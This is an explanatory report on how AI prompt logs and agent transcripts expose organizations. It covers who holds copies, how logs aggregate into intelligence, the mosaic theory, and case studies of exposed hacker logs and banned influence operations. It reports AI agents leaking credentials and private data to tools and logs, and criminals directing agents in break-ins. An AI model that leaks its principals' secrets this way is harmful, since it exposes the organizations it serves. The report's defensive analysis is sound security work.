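# Prompt logs as an intelligence and counterintelligence exposure for organizations using AI

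## What is a prompt log, and who holds a copy of it?

A prompt log is a stored record of what people and software have sent to an AI model and what the model sent back. Companies keep these logs for billing, troubleshooting, detecting misuse, and satisfying auditors. An organization whose staff consult a model all day unintentionally creates a continuous record of its own work, and other companies often hold copies of it.

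A *prompt* is everything sent to the model in one request, including the question, any attached files, the application's standing instructions and usually the earlier conversation. The model's output is the *completion*. *Metadata* is data about a request other than its text, such as the account, time, network address, model name and request size in tokens (fragments of words). The *provider* is the company that offers access to the model and receives the customer's prompts.

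### The path of one request

Suppose Mara Lind, an analyst at a pump manufacturer called Brackwell (both invented), asks an AI agent on a work laptop why a data export failed overnight. An agent is a model that can use tools to open files, run commands or search the web, and its next step depends on the results. The log entry might look like this.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 21:42:08 UTC |
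| Account | m.lind@brackwell.example |
| Network address | 203.0.113.24 |
| Conversation ID | conv_7f31 |
| Model and server | example-model-2 at api.provider.example |
| Size | 18,412 tokens in, 236 tokens out |
| Typed question | Why did last night's price export fail? |
| Command the agent ran | cat /home/mlind/tarnbrook-bid/export.env |
| Result of the command | DB_HOST=erp-prod-02; DB_PASSWORD=Tern4471; TARGET=Tarnbrook Valves |
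| Completion | The export failed because the database refused the password in export.env. |

The first six rows are metadata and the last four are text. Several of the fields come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open format for recording calls to AI models. OpenTelemetry makes the message text optional and warns that it is likely to contain sensitive information. Anyone who reads this entry learns three things that Lind never typed: that Brackwell is preparing a bid for Tarnbrook Valves, the name of a database server, and a password that may work elsewhere.

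The first copy stays on the laptop. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program saves transcripts to disk unencrypted, including file contents, command output and anything the user pasted. Only the operating system's file permissions protect them, so a program running under Lind's account could read them all. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but those from the desktop app generally stay until someone sets a limit. The developer Willison (2025), who reported having 379 MB of transcripts, objected to the deletion and published a setting that delays it for 274 years.

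The request may go from the laptop to a company gateway, a server through which an employer sends its AI traffic to enforce access rules and track costs in one place. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* describes the data that Splunk, a log-analysis product, can collect from such a gateway: the user, the application, the model, the region, the estimated cost, the tool calls, and the prompts and responses. A security team can search all of this data, which can cover everyone who uses the gateway rather than just the one person whose history is on the laptop.

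Some organizations also use a *router*, a service that accepts a request and forwards it to one of several companies able to run the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the customer's encrypted session and opens a second one to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in readable form while it handles the request. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that, with a coding agent, this includes material from the customer's code repository.

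The customer mostly has to take the operator's word on whether the router stores what it can read. OpenRouter, a commercial router, says that it keeps prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, with exceptions for abuse prevention and suspected child sexual abuse material. It stores metadata for every request, though, and does not offer a way to delete that activity log. The companies that receive prompts from the router have their own retention policies, and a router may forward a prompt through hosts that the customer never hears of.

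An intermediary can also hide who sent a prompt. DuckDuckGo removes users' network addresses before it passes a chat to a model company, so the request appears to come from DuckDuckGo rather than from an individual. The prompt itself still has to reach the model, so if Lind names Brackwell in it, the model company receives that name.

The *inference host* is the company whose machines run the model. On ordinary hardware, it needs the text in readable form to do that. It may be neither the company that the customer pays nor the company that developed the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it, so the developer need never receive a prompt. With closed models, the host depends on the sales channel. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, handles the prompts of customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. But requests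 made through Microsoft Foundry go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

These arrangements change quickly, so a company's earlier check of who holds its prompts may be out of date. In June 2026 AWS's *Data retention* described a setting, required for certain models, that let AWS keep customers' data and share it with the models' developers. By November the same page ruled out such sharing. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS now keeps prompts and completions for up to 30 days and may review them itself, because the developer makes human review a condition of access.

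When a developer runs its own model, the same company receives the prompts as both developer and host. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and labels from automated classifiers. Eligible customers can instead arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", which may leave the storage region the customer chose. The network company Cloudflare decrypts traffic on OpenAI's behalf for requests to its US and European regional addresses, so even a direct connection can involve an intermediary.

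Copies can also end up in the tools that administrators use to monitor software performance. Claude Code can export events to a central store. Anthropic redacts prompt text and tool contents from these exports by default, but an administrator can include them. Whatever the setting, every Claude Code event carries the user's email address and organization and session identifiers, according to Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic. For Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* also lists folder paths and error messages, and an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. If an outside firm runs the store, that firm also holds a copy. Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy* lists system prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results among the data that its monitoring service keeps.

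Before Claude Code's web tool opens a page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check, by default even when another company hosts the model. Repeated visits to Tarnbrook's website would show up in these checks without any prompt text.

### Why an agent's log holds more than a chat log

In a chat, the user chooses what to type or attach, but an agent gathers its own material, all of which goes into the next prompt. The password in Lind's entry would therefore be sent again with later requests in the same session.

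Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, distinguish two kinds of leak. Secret values, such as passwords and access keys, let a reader into a system or account. Other strings, such as file paths, hostnames and email addresses, don't grant access but do identify people, projects or machines. Their example is a path ending in "legal/layoff_bob.pdf", which discloses a good deal even if nobody opens the document. They also describe an agent that exposed an access key by listing the programs running on a machine. The key was in one program's full command line, inside a longer shell expression where a scanner that looks for plain "key = value" text would miss it.

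*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined all 45 agent sessions stored on one Intel developer's workstation between April and October 2026. The developer prompted the agent about 2,300 times, and the agent ran tools 20,577 times, or nearly nine times per prompt. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 records across 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were the developer's own prompts. The other 1,282 were messages the agent wrote and arguments it passed to its tools. One developer using one product can't supply a rate for anyone else, but in this case training staff not to type passwords would have dealt with only about 3% of the records.

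A string that looks like a credential may not be one. Khan and K S found 208 high-confidence matches for access tokens, but only five distinct tokens among them. Two measures describe how well such a search works: *precision*, the share of flagged items that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true items that the search flags. The same study tested a rule that linked two sessions as continuing the same work if the gap between them was ten minutes or less. The rule flagged seven pairs of sessions, and six were correct, so its precision was 6/7, or about 86%. But 24 pairs were connected, so its recall was 6/24, or 25%.

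Whether recall or precision matters more depends on who is searching. A thief going through a stolen log can tolerate poor recall, since one working password may be enough. A company that wants to remove every password from its prompts before sending them needs recall close to 100%, and will accept some false alarms to get it.

Users can tell little about any of this from the agent's final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, tested five models on 100 scenarios each. Agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the data appeared even more often in the logs of their internal reasoning. The answers that users saw leaked almost nothing. One of the models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, so current models may well score differently. The gap between logs and answers is less likely to disappear, because a log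 of an agent's working steps can include material that the agent rightly leaves out of its answer.

### Five possible readers

| Reader | Text | Metadata | What limits the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, including any router or inference host | Everything that passes through its systems in readable form | Account, time, size and model; often the network address | It sees only the traffic that reaches it |
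| Insider | Whatever the person's role opens, up to every employee's conversations | The same | Access rules |
| Outside intruder | Whatever the breached store contains | The same | Nobody can steal a record that no longer exists |
| Network observer | None | Addresses, timing and sizes of encrypted packets | Encryption |
| Authority with legal power | Whatever a holder has kept or must keep | The same | Jurisdiction and the scope of the order |

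Insider access is easy to underestimate. According to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), workspace owners on OpenAI's business plan can retrieve time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and the "memories" that ChatGPT stores about a user. They can also send workspace logs to legal-discovery and security software, where more people may have access. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that OpenAI reworded its enterprise privacy terms on May 28, 2026 so that administrators can view, export and delete users' conversations. Under the earlier wording, only the users could view them. A reviewer at AWS or an engineer at a routing service is also an insider, even though neither works for the customer.

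How much an intruder gets depends on which store they breach. Lind's laptop exposes Lind's work, Brackwell's gateway exposes the whole company's, and a router that keeps prompts exposes the work of many companies. Collecting logs in one place makes them easier for a security team to search, but also easier for a thief to find.

The network observer, such as an internet carrier or someone on the same office network, cannot read the text. Xie and colleagues list what a router's operator can still see when special hardware hides the text, including the lengths of the request and response, their timing, the rhythm at which the answer streams back, the network address and the token counts. The network observer can also see sizes, timing and addresses, but not the account or the exact token counts.

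An authority can seek prompt logs from whichever company holds them, without needing technical access. OpenAI reserves the right to keep abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days where the law requires it, and OpenRouter shares prompt data to meet legal duties. A company that has stored nothing has little to hand over about past use, but the law can require it to keep records in future.

### Intelligence and counterintelligence

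The *intelligence* question is what a reader can learn about Brackwell from its logs. They may learn it from a single entry, like the one above, or from hundreds of routine ones that together show which departments are busy and what they are working on. The *counterintelligence* question is how Brackwell finds out that someone is reading the logs, limits what that person can see, or misleads them.

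Attackers and defenders can both use prompt logs. Soto suggests searching gateway logs for off-hours activity, unexpected changes of provider and odd tool use, any of which might indicate a stolen account. To run those searches, Brackwell has to keep the logs, which gives it another store to defend. Brackwell can monitor its own laptops and gateway, but it can't see who opens its records at a router or an inference host. To detect access to those copies, it could plant a *canary token*, a unique fake secret such as a password, in a file such as export.env. If someone later tries to use the fake password, Brackwell learns that a copy has been read, and if it put a different fake on each route, it may learn which copy.

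## What can many ordinary prompts reveal about an organization?

Lind's log entry alone revealed a planned bid, a server name and a password. Most prompts reveal much less. If someone at Brackwell asks for a politer version of an email, or what a clause in a lease means, a stranger who saw only that prompt would learn almost nothing about the company. *Aggregation* means combining items that each reveal little to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them.

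A question can be sensitive without containing a secret. *ChatGPT and large language models*, a 2023 blog post by David C and Paul J for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that who asks a question, and when, can matter. It gives the example of a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee. It also warns that information builds up across all the queries from one login.

### From single prompts to a conclusion

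Suppose Brackwell's managers have told everyone working on the purchase of Tarnbrook Valves never to type the target's name. Over six weeks the company's staff send several thousand prompts, including these four:

- A lawyer asks at what turnover a merger needs a competition authority's approval.
- A finance analyst asks how to value a manufacturer's unfinished orders.
- A personnel manager asks what happens to pension rights when staff move to a new employer.
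- A database engineer asks how to merge two customer lists that use different part numbers.

Anyone who wants to know what Brackwell is planning can work through the log in five steps. The first is to extract the account, time and topic from each prompt, along with any names, figures and assumptions behind the question. The personnel manager, for example, assumed that some employees may change employer. Language models make this kind of reading cheap. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) gave four models the complete public records of sixteen invented companies and asked 128 questions about each company. This cost between $0.03 and $2.73 in total per model.

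Next, the reader links prompts by account, conversation or project folder. The four prompts above come from four people in four departments, but all four accounts belong to Brackwell. Where a name is missing, the reader can also link prompts by users' habits. *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) examines the server logs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes companies' official filings. People at Apple looked up Apple's own filings about ten times as often as those of Alphabet, the next most viewed company. It is therefore a fair guess that a network address belongs to the company whose filings its users look up most.

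The reader then groups the linked prompts by topic, as Anthropic's monitoring system Clio does with conversations, which can bring together questions that share no words. For example, *Promptly Profiled* (Lewis, 2023) contains 50 prompts that Lewis, a research director at the security company NCC Group, had sent to ChatGPT. Six of them concern the Internet Printing Protocol, a standard for sending jobs to printers. Lewis asked in two of these where the standard's wording is vague enough to cause security flaws, in three for a fuzzer (a program that feeds software malformed data to make it fail), and in one for a summary. Together they look like a project to find weaknesses in printing software, but there may never have been one, since Lewis describes the history as early experimentation with some frivolous questions mixed in.

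Following each group over time shows when the work began and how fast it is growing. Al Ameen did this with a public log of the security certificates for web addresses belonging to Palantir, a data-analysis company. In a sample of 500 certificates, the numbered hosts for its status pages increased from 38 in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026, in effect a count of Palantir's deployments. At Brackwell, the same method would reveal that four departments began asking merger questions within the same six weeks.

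Hiding such a pattern is hard once someone is watching it. Al Ameen cites a retailer that numbered its orders consecutively, which had let investors estimate its sales. When the retailer began skipping numbers, investors could detect this by placing orders at timed intervals. A team that abruptly stops asking about mergers may likewise reveal something by the change.

In the last step a model writes up the findings, usually with quotations as evidence, and these quotations need checking. In a blind audit, Al Ameen checked whether the word-for-word quotations given with correct answers established those answers. They did in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 3 of 98 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the other cases the quotation was incomplete, irrelevant or contrary to the answer. A reader who trusts such a summary can therefore mistake a correct guess for a finding supported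 by evidence.

Prompts from coding assistants can expose an organization's source code because the assistants fill them with fragments from nearby files. In *CodeCloak*, Finkman Noah, Shapira and colleagues (2024) devised a method for reassembling a developer's codebase from the fragments in successive prompts. They needed it to evaluate a tool that alters prompts before they leave the company.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

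Intelligence services inferred plans from routine records long before language models existed. Al Ameen recounts a wartime audit of routine flight filings. An enemy had been able to use the filings to anticipate a third of bombing missions, and the share fell to one in twenty after the filings were changed.

American lawyers call the underlying idea the *mosaic theory*. The first detailed study of it was Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), a student Note in the Yale Law Journal. Pozen describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use alone can become significant in combination. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from federal agencies. An agency that wants to withhold a harmless-looking document can argue that an adversary might combine it with others.

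Courts have accepted this reasoning. In *CIA v. Sims*, the Supreme Court observed that what seems trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. A federal appeals court quoted the line in 2010 in a case about police surveillance, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* recounts. In that case the reasoning hurt the government's position, because it suggested that long monitoring could intrude on privacy even if no single observation did.

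The main criticism is that the theory can justify withholding anything. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies, which relied on it more aggressively after September 11, 2001, had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse. If an agency never has to name the other pieces of the mosaic, nobody can show that a particular piece is harmless. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

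A company's security department could make the same argument against AI tools, since any prompt might be the missing piece. No one could challenge that claim unless the department said what it feared someone could infer, which prompts supported that inference, and how strongly.

### What four clues are worth

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to estimate the odds that Brackwell is planning an acquisition. The analyst starts with the odds estimated before reading the log, then multiplies them, for each clue, by how many times more likely that clue is if the plan exists than if it doesn't.

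Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and each of the four prompts is five times likelier if there is a plan. The odds then grow like this:

| Clues | Odds for and against a plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

No single prompt raises the probability above 5%, yet the four together make the plan likely. This is the mosaic theory at its strongest.

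The multiplication is valid only if the clues arise independently, both when there is a plan and when there isn't. Suppose the lawyer had just given a training session on mergers, and the other three employees asked their questions because of it. Their prompts would then largely repeat one piece of evidence. If the four prompts overlap so much that they count as only two independent clues, the odds are 25 to 99 and the probability is about 20%. An outsider with the log may be unable to tell whether the prompts are independent.

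Someone reading the logs can also go wrong by picking clues to fit the theory. Several thousand prompts from a manufacturer may well include four that suggest an acquisition when nobody is planning one. The factor of five is also invented. If each clue only doubled the odds, four independent clues would raise them to 16 to 99, a probability of 14%.

### Evidence from records of who looked up whom

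The SEC's logs record which network address requested which company's filings, so they resemble the metadata of a prompt log without the prompt text. Bernard and colleagues used logs from 2004 to 2015 to identify 579 companies by their network addresses and count how often each one downloaded its rivals' filings. They suggest that some firms may use the SEC's site so that a rival doesn't see them visiting the rival's own website, though the SEC still logs their requests.

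The downloads helped predict takeovers. When a company's downloads of a rival's filings were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, its odds of acquiring that rival the next year were 55% to 61% higher. Given one pair of companies that merged and one pair that didn't, a model using only the downloads would rate the merging pair as more likely to merge about 73% of the time. Adding other facts about the companies raised that to more than 89%.

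The timing was informative too. The acquirer's interest in the target, measured against downloads for a similar company that was not a target, grew mainly in the three months before the announcement. It peaked in the month of the announcement, at five to six times its level in the early months of the preceding year, but by then the news was public.

An increase of about 60% in the odds is much weaker evidence than the factor of five in the Brackwell example. Four independent signals of that strength would raise odds of 1 to 99 to only about 6.5 to 99, a probability of about 6%. The comparison is rough because Bernard and colleagues measured how much companies looked, not what their employees wanted to know. The text of a prompt might reveal far more, but there is no comparable measurement for it.

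Repetition can make a weak signal much stronger. In *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Flugum, Lee and Souther used the same SEC logs to look for investors who knew about a campaign in advance. Activist investors buy into a company to press for changes, and at the time they had ten days to disclose a stake of more than 5%. The researchers looked for addresses at investment firms that downloaded the target's filings during those ten days but not in the previous 50. One such download might be a coincidence, so they counted an address only if it fit this pattern in at least two campaigns by the same activist.

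When such an address was present, trading in the target's shares was heavier before the disclosure, and returns in the ten days after it were 2.5% to 2.9% higher. The paper concludes that activists were leaking their plans to friendly investors. Its analysis used network addresses, company names and dates, but not the contents of any messages.

### Experiments with language models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what a reader could infer about a company from its staff's real prompts. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) came closest, using AI agents' web searches rather than staff prompts. To answer each question, an agent had to go back and forth between a company's private documents and the public web. A second model, playing the adversary, saw the agent's searches in order but none of the documents or answers. The documents were synthetic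 and described three companies.

In one example, an agent makes two searches about the growth in online traffic at a grocer called Lee's Market in 2020. Its third search, about something else, includes the figure 15%, which the agent found in a private file. An adversary who sees the three searches can work out that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%, although that fact appears in none of them.

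An agent built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, leaked private information in 34.0% of runs. After training that rewarded only task success, it averaged 7.4 searches per task, up from 3.8, and leaked in 51.8% of runs. But the wording of the searches mattered more than their number. A version trained for both task success and privacy made 5.1 searches per task, more than the original, but leaked in only 6.5% of runs. It named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% for the original.

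The 34.0% figure is based on a low bar for a leak, because it includes partly correct inferences and because in one of the two tests the adversary was given the private questions and only had to answer them. It also doesn't measure how often the adversary needed several searches, since a single search may sometimes have revealed the fact. A stronger model inferred more from the same searches. On 100 test tasks, leakage for the original agent was 38.3% in the main evaluation and 52.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 as adversary and judge. Gurung and colleagues describe their set-up as a stress test because the adversary sees every search for one task with no other traffic mixed in. A model provider would instead see the prompts themselves, including any private text the agent had put in them.

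Al Ameen's results are a warning against reading too much into a high score. The paper splits the share of questions that a reader answers correctly into two parts:

*A = L × R + G*

*L* is the share of questions whose answers the record supports, *R* is the share of those that the reader gets right, and *G* is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck. Only *L × R* measures leakage that the reader has exploited. For most companies at most times, the correct answer to "Is an acquisition pending?" is "no", so a reader can get it right without learning anything from the record. Always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, scored 479 out of 1,842, or 26%.

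For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the four models or two versions of Al Ameen's own software ever gave a correct answer. None of them attempted 19 of those questions, including the ones about the target of an acquisition, the months of cash left and the time needed to replace a supplier. Stronger models were available and might have found more, but the main obstacle seems to have been that companies don't publish such facts. When Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated 235 missing facts, including some of these, the four models recovered between 51% and 73% of the 235.

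Prompts may contain much of what public records leave out, because employees working on a takeover or a cash forecast have reason to ask a model about it. A prompt log could therefore contain more information than anything Al Ameen tested. This is an inference, though, and staff may ask questions related to a secret without ever stating it, as in the four Brackwell prompts.

### Who knows what

A rival might want to know which of Brackwell's engineers to hire away, and a spy might want to know whom to approach. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested whether models could estimate people's expertise from their workplace messages. The study used 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people posted between April 2017 and November 2024. Seven models picked out skills and technical terms and judged how well each person knew them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge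 of those terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' estimates.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and half of its estimates were within 15 points. The three OpenAI models were off by about 33 points. One person had posted 3 messages and another 10,819. Estimates tended to be poor for people with very few messages, but beyond that, more text barely helped. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the extra text was small talk, acknowledgements and scheduling.

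If self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points. An average error of 21 is a small improvement on that, and only the two Gemini models had errors below 25. The self-ratings may also be wrong. People rated only terms that the models had found, so the average error doesn't include skills that a model missed altogether. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

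Slack messages also differ from prompts because people mostly tell colleagues what they know but often ask a model about what they don't. A log of questions might therefore be a better guide to the gaps in a team's knowledge than to its experts. From Lewis's 50 prompts, ChatGPT did correctly describe their author as a senior cybersecurity professional who was probably in the UK. But the writer mentions working for a leading cybersecurity consultancy in one prompt and asks about NCC Group by name in two, so ChatGPT took part of this description directly from the text rather than inferring it.

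Other inferences are plausible but have less evidence. Engineers who ask about an error message often paste the software's version number with it, and an attacker could look up that version in public lists of known flaws. Negotiators might ask a model to calculate the return on a purchase at £40 million, £44 million and £47 million, but never at £50 million, which would suggest where their limit lies.

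| Possible inference | Clues in the prompts | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Projects and their timing | Several departments take up related topics at once | Bernard and colleagues predicted acquisitions from downloads; no test on staff prompts |
| Who knows what | The subjects each person raises, and how expertly | Watanabe and Ishimaru used Slack messages; no comparable test on prompts |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Version numbers, error messages, repeated questions about one fault | No test of combined prompts |
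| Negotiating limits | The prices and terms that staff ask a model to compare | No direct test; Gurung and colleagues showed that single private figures can leak through searches |

### What a filter counts

Many companies try to control this exposure with filters that inspect each prompt for sensitive data. The largest recent count of such exposures is in *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) by Harmonic Security, which sells software that monitors employees' use of AI tools. Harmonic reports 579,113 sensitive exposures in 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads during 2025, or about 26 per 1,000. Code was the largest category, with 153,539, followed by legal discussion with 128,918 and data on mergers and acquisitions with 72,723. Passwords and other credentials accounted for 5,903.

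The data come from browser use at companies in the US and UK that had bought the product, so they probably omit most of what coding agents send. Harmonic gives no precision or recall for its detector. The same secret can also be exposed more than once, so 72,723 pieces of merger data could relate to a few dozen deals or to thousands. Khan and K S had the same problem on a small scale because nearly all their matches for access tokens were repeats.

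At least 21.9 million of the prompts and files contained nothing that Harmonic counted as sensitive, but prompts like these can still reveal something when combined. A filter might flag the Brackwell lawyer's question because it mentions a merger. But Harmonic advises customers to distinguish public legal research from confidential matters, and a filter that did this well would allow the question. It would also have no reason to stop the other three prompts. Making the filter more precise would therefore not hide the acquisition, and might remove the only warning that it was exposed.

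Translation tools received 4.1 million prompts, in which Harmonic flagged 10,541 exposures, about one for every 390 prompts. Yet a company that suddenly starts translating employment contracts from Polish reveals which country it is interested in, regardless of what the contracts contain. Harmonic acknowledges that several related prompts can together reveal revenue expectations or investment decisions, even when each one seems to reveal little.

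To catch this, a company would have to examine its prompts together, as an adversary would, but it may not have them all. Harmonic traced 98,034 of the exposures, or 16.9%, to free personal accounts, whose histories employers can't normally see. The providers can see them, although they may not know where each user works.

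## What have people who read real prompt logs learned from them?

AI companies seldom publish what they find in customers' prompts, except those of users they ban for scams, computer break-ins or propaganda campaigns. Security researchers also sometimes find logs that criminals have left exposed. Most of the organizations in these cases are gangs or state propaganda offices, but like Brackwell they have staff, budgets and managers who want progress reports.

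### What hackers left exposed

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, draws on prompt histories and related files from hackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar tools. These are local files, like the transcripts on Lind's laptop. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers had accidentally put them online.

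The files often showed whom the hackers were targeting. One operator's target list contained 9,180 internet hosts with no common industry or country, and the output folders held data from 54 targets. Talos had no conversations from this operator, only the standing instructions written for the AI, the tools, and their results. The instructions alone revealed details such as which services the operator wanted passwords for and how many passwords the operator had already collected. Talos concluded with medium confidence that the operator was a French speaker, because the files included working notes in French and a line recording that the user dictated in French.

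Another set of files appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher who was looking for security flaws in a company's systems through a private program on Bugcrowd, a platform that pays for such reports. The instruction file listed which of the company's hosts the researcher could test and what the program would pay, from $100 for a minor flaw to $1,600 for a serious one. The set also included more than 40 findings, each with its evidence. A thief who found these files would have had a list of the company's possible weaknesses, even if nobody at the company had ever sent a prompt.

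Talos judged the hackers' skill from their questions and errors. The operator of a bulk-mail platform understood how email providers rate and slow down senders, but left nearly all the programming to the AI, sometimes telling it only "u do it". Talos rated this person intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and novice to intermediate at writing software. Another operator, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, was comfortable with standard testing tools but asked what cookies were and how to run code the AI had written. This fits the idea that questions are a good guide to what someone doesn't know, although Talos had no independent measure of anyone's ability.

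The division of labor between people and AI was also easy to see. People usually set the goal, and the AI chose the steps and carried them out. In two long sessions with a Chinese-speaking operator, the AI took more than 4,200 actions. Another group had divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents with roles such as scout and navigator, and had written 15 numbered playbooks for them, so its files showed how the group was organized and how it operated.

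The logs also recorded the bulk-mail operator's problems. Throughout the period covered, the operator's messages failed a standard check of which domain sent an email. The delivery statistics were also unreliable, and the operator questioned a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The same sessions contained the marketing plan for a mobile game that was apparently still in development. A competitor reading them would have learned about both the game and the trouble with its launch.

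### What the hackers' logs left unsettled

A plan in a log may never have been carried out. The bulk-mail sessions show that the AI wrote the marketing emails for the game, but not that anyone sent them. A Turkish-speaking operator discussed having one AI direct several others, with orders sent through the messaging app Telegram, but Talos found no evidence that this system ever worked. The same person used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The proof of this came from payment records, and the recovered conversations didn't directly link the AI to the mining tools.

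Intent was even harder to determine. Talos had 64 sessions from the Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator but could not tell whether the work was authorized. The operator called it a security test, worked on a client's test system and supplied a report bearing a security company's name, but also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target.

People also lie to models. The bulk-mail operator told the AI that the addresses came from about 50 million former users of the operator's own site, and the AI accepted this. Elsewhere in the files, the operator described the same lists as other companies' customers. Talos caught the contradiction by comparing several sessions. It also found old complaints online about how the site had collected addresses.

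Even the account name in a prompt log can be misleading. Axios reports that some of the hackers appeared to be using stolen corporate AI accounts, so anyone who relied on the metadata would have attributed the hackers' prompts to the companies that owned the accounts.

### The research center's payroll

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. It has a section on "internal reporting" for each group.

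The Russian group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, partly through the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A check of the center's publications would therefore have found little AI-written text.

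The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI inferred from this that the group probably controlled the center, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

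OpenAI combined what it saw in the accounts with what it could find in public:

| Finding | Evidence from ChatGPT use | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Russians probably ran the center | Reports about pay, hiring and firing | None reported |
| The Russian group took a special interest in Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary force | It asked about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organization | None reported |
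| The Russian group's false stories reached the public | The operators' own claims of success | Fact-checks and official denials |
| The Iranian group placed articles in real news outlets | Internal reports | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

Some of the Russian campaign was already public, but its connection to Russia was not. In May 2026, a fake recording of a water-company employee claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators' updates to their bosses revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

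The Iranian group pitched its articles about the war between the US and Iran under the names of at least seven fake journalists. Anyone could have found the articles by searching for the bylines, but only if they knew that the same group was using all seven names.

Neither set of accounts was traced to a named sponsor. Johnson notes that OpenAI didn't attribute the Russian activity to any particular government agency, and that the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

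### A status report about a refused plan

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the most detailed reading of one user's prompts. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a six-part campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with five of those six parts. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

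The report named a hashtag that the operators claimed to have launched, and it was unusual enough to search for. OpenAI found a small number of uses on several sites from late October, next to memes that matched the plan's themes. Few people had seen this material. The most-viewed YouTube video had four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. OpenAI may have missed some material, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

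Other reports by the same user described work going back years. One described how operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on these operations, and mentioned similar teams elsewhere. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments, a low success rate that an organization might well want to hide.

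OpenAI couldn't confirm the staffing figures, which came from the user, or much of the described activity, which took place offline or left traces that only the social media companies could see. Officials writing to their superiors may also exaggerate. The rare hashtag is stronger evidence than the figure of 300 operators because OpenAI could check it independently.

According to the user's updates, the teams mostly used models they ran on their own machines, but one person's habit of editing reports with ChatGPT was enough to expose the program to an American company.

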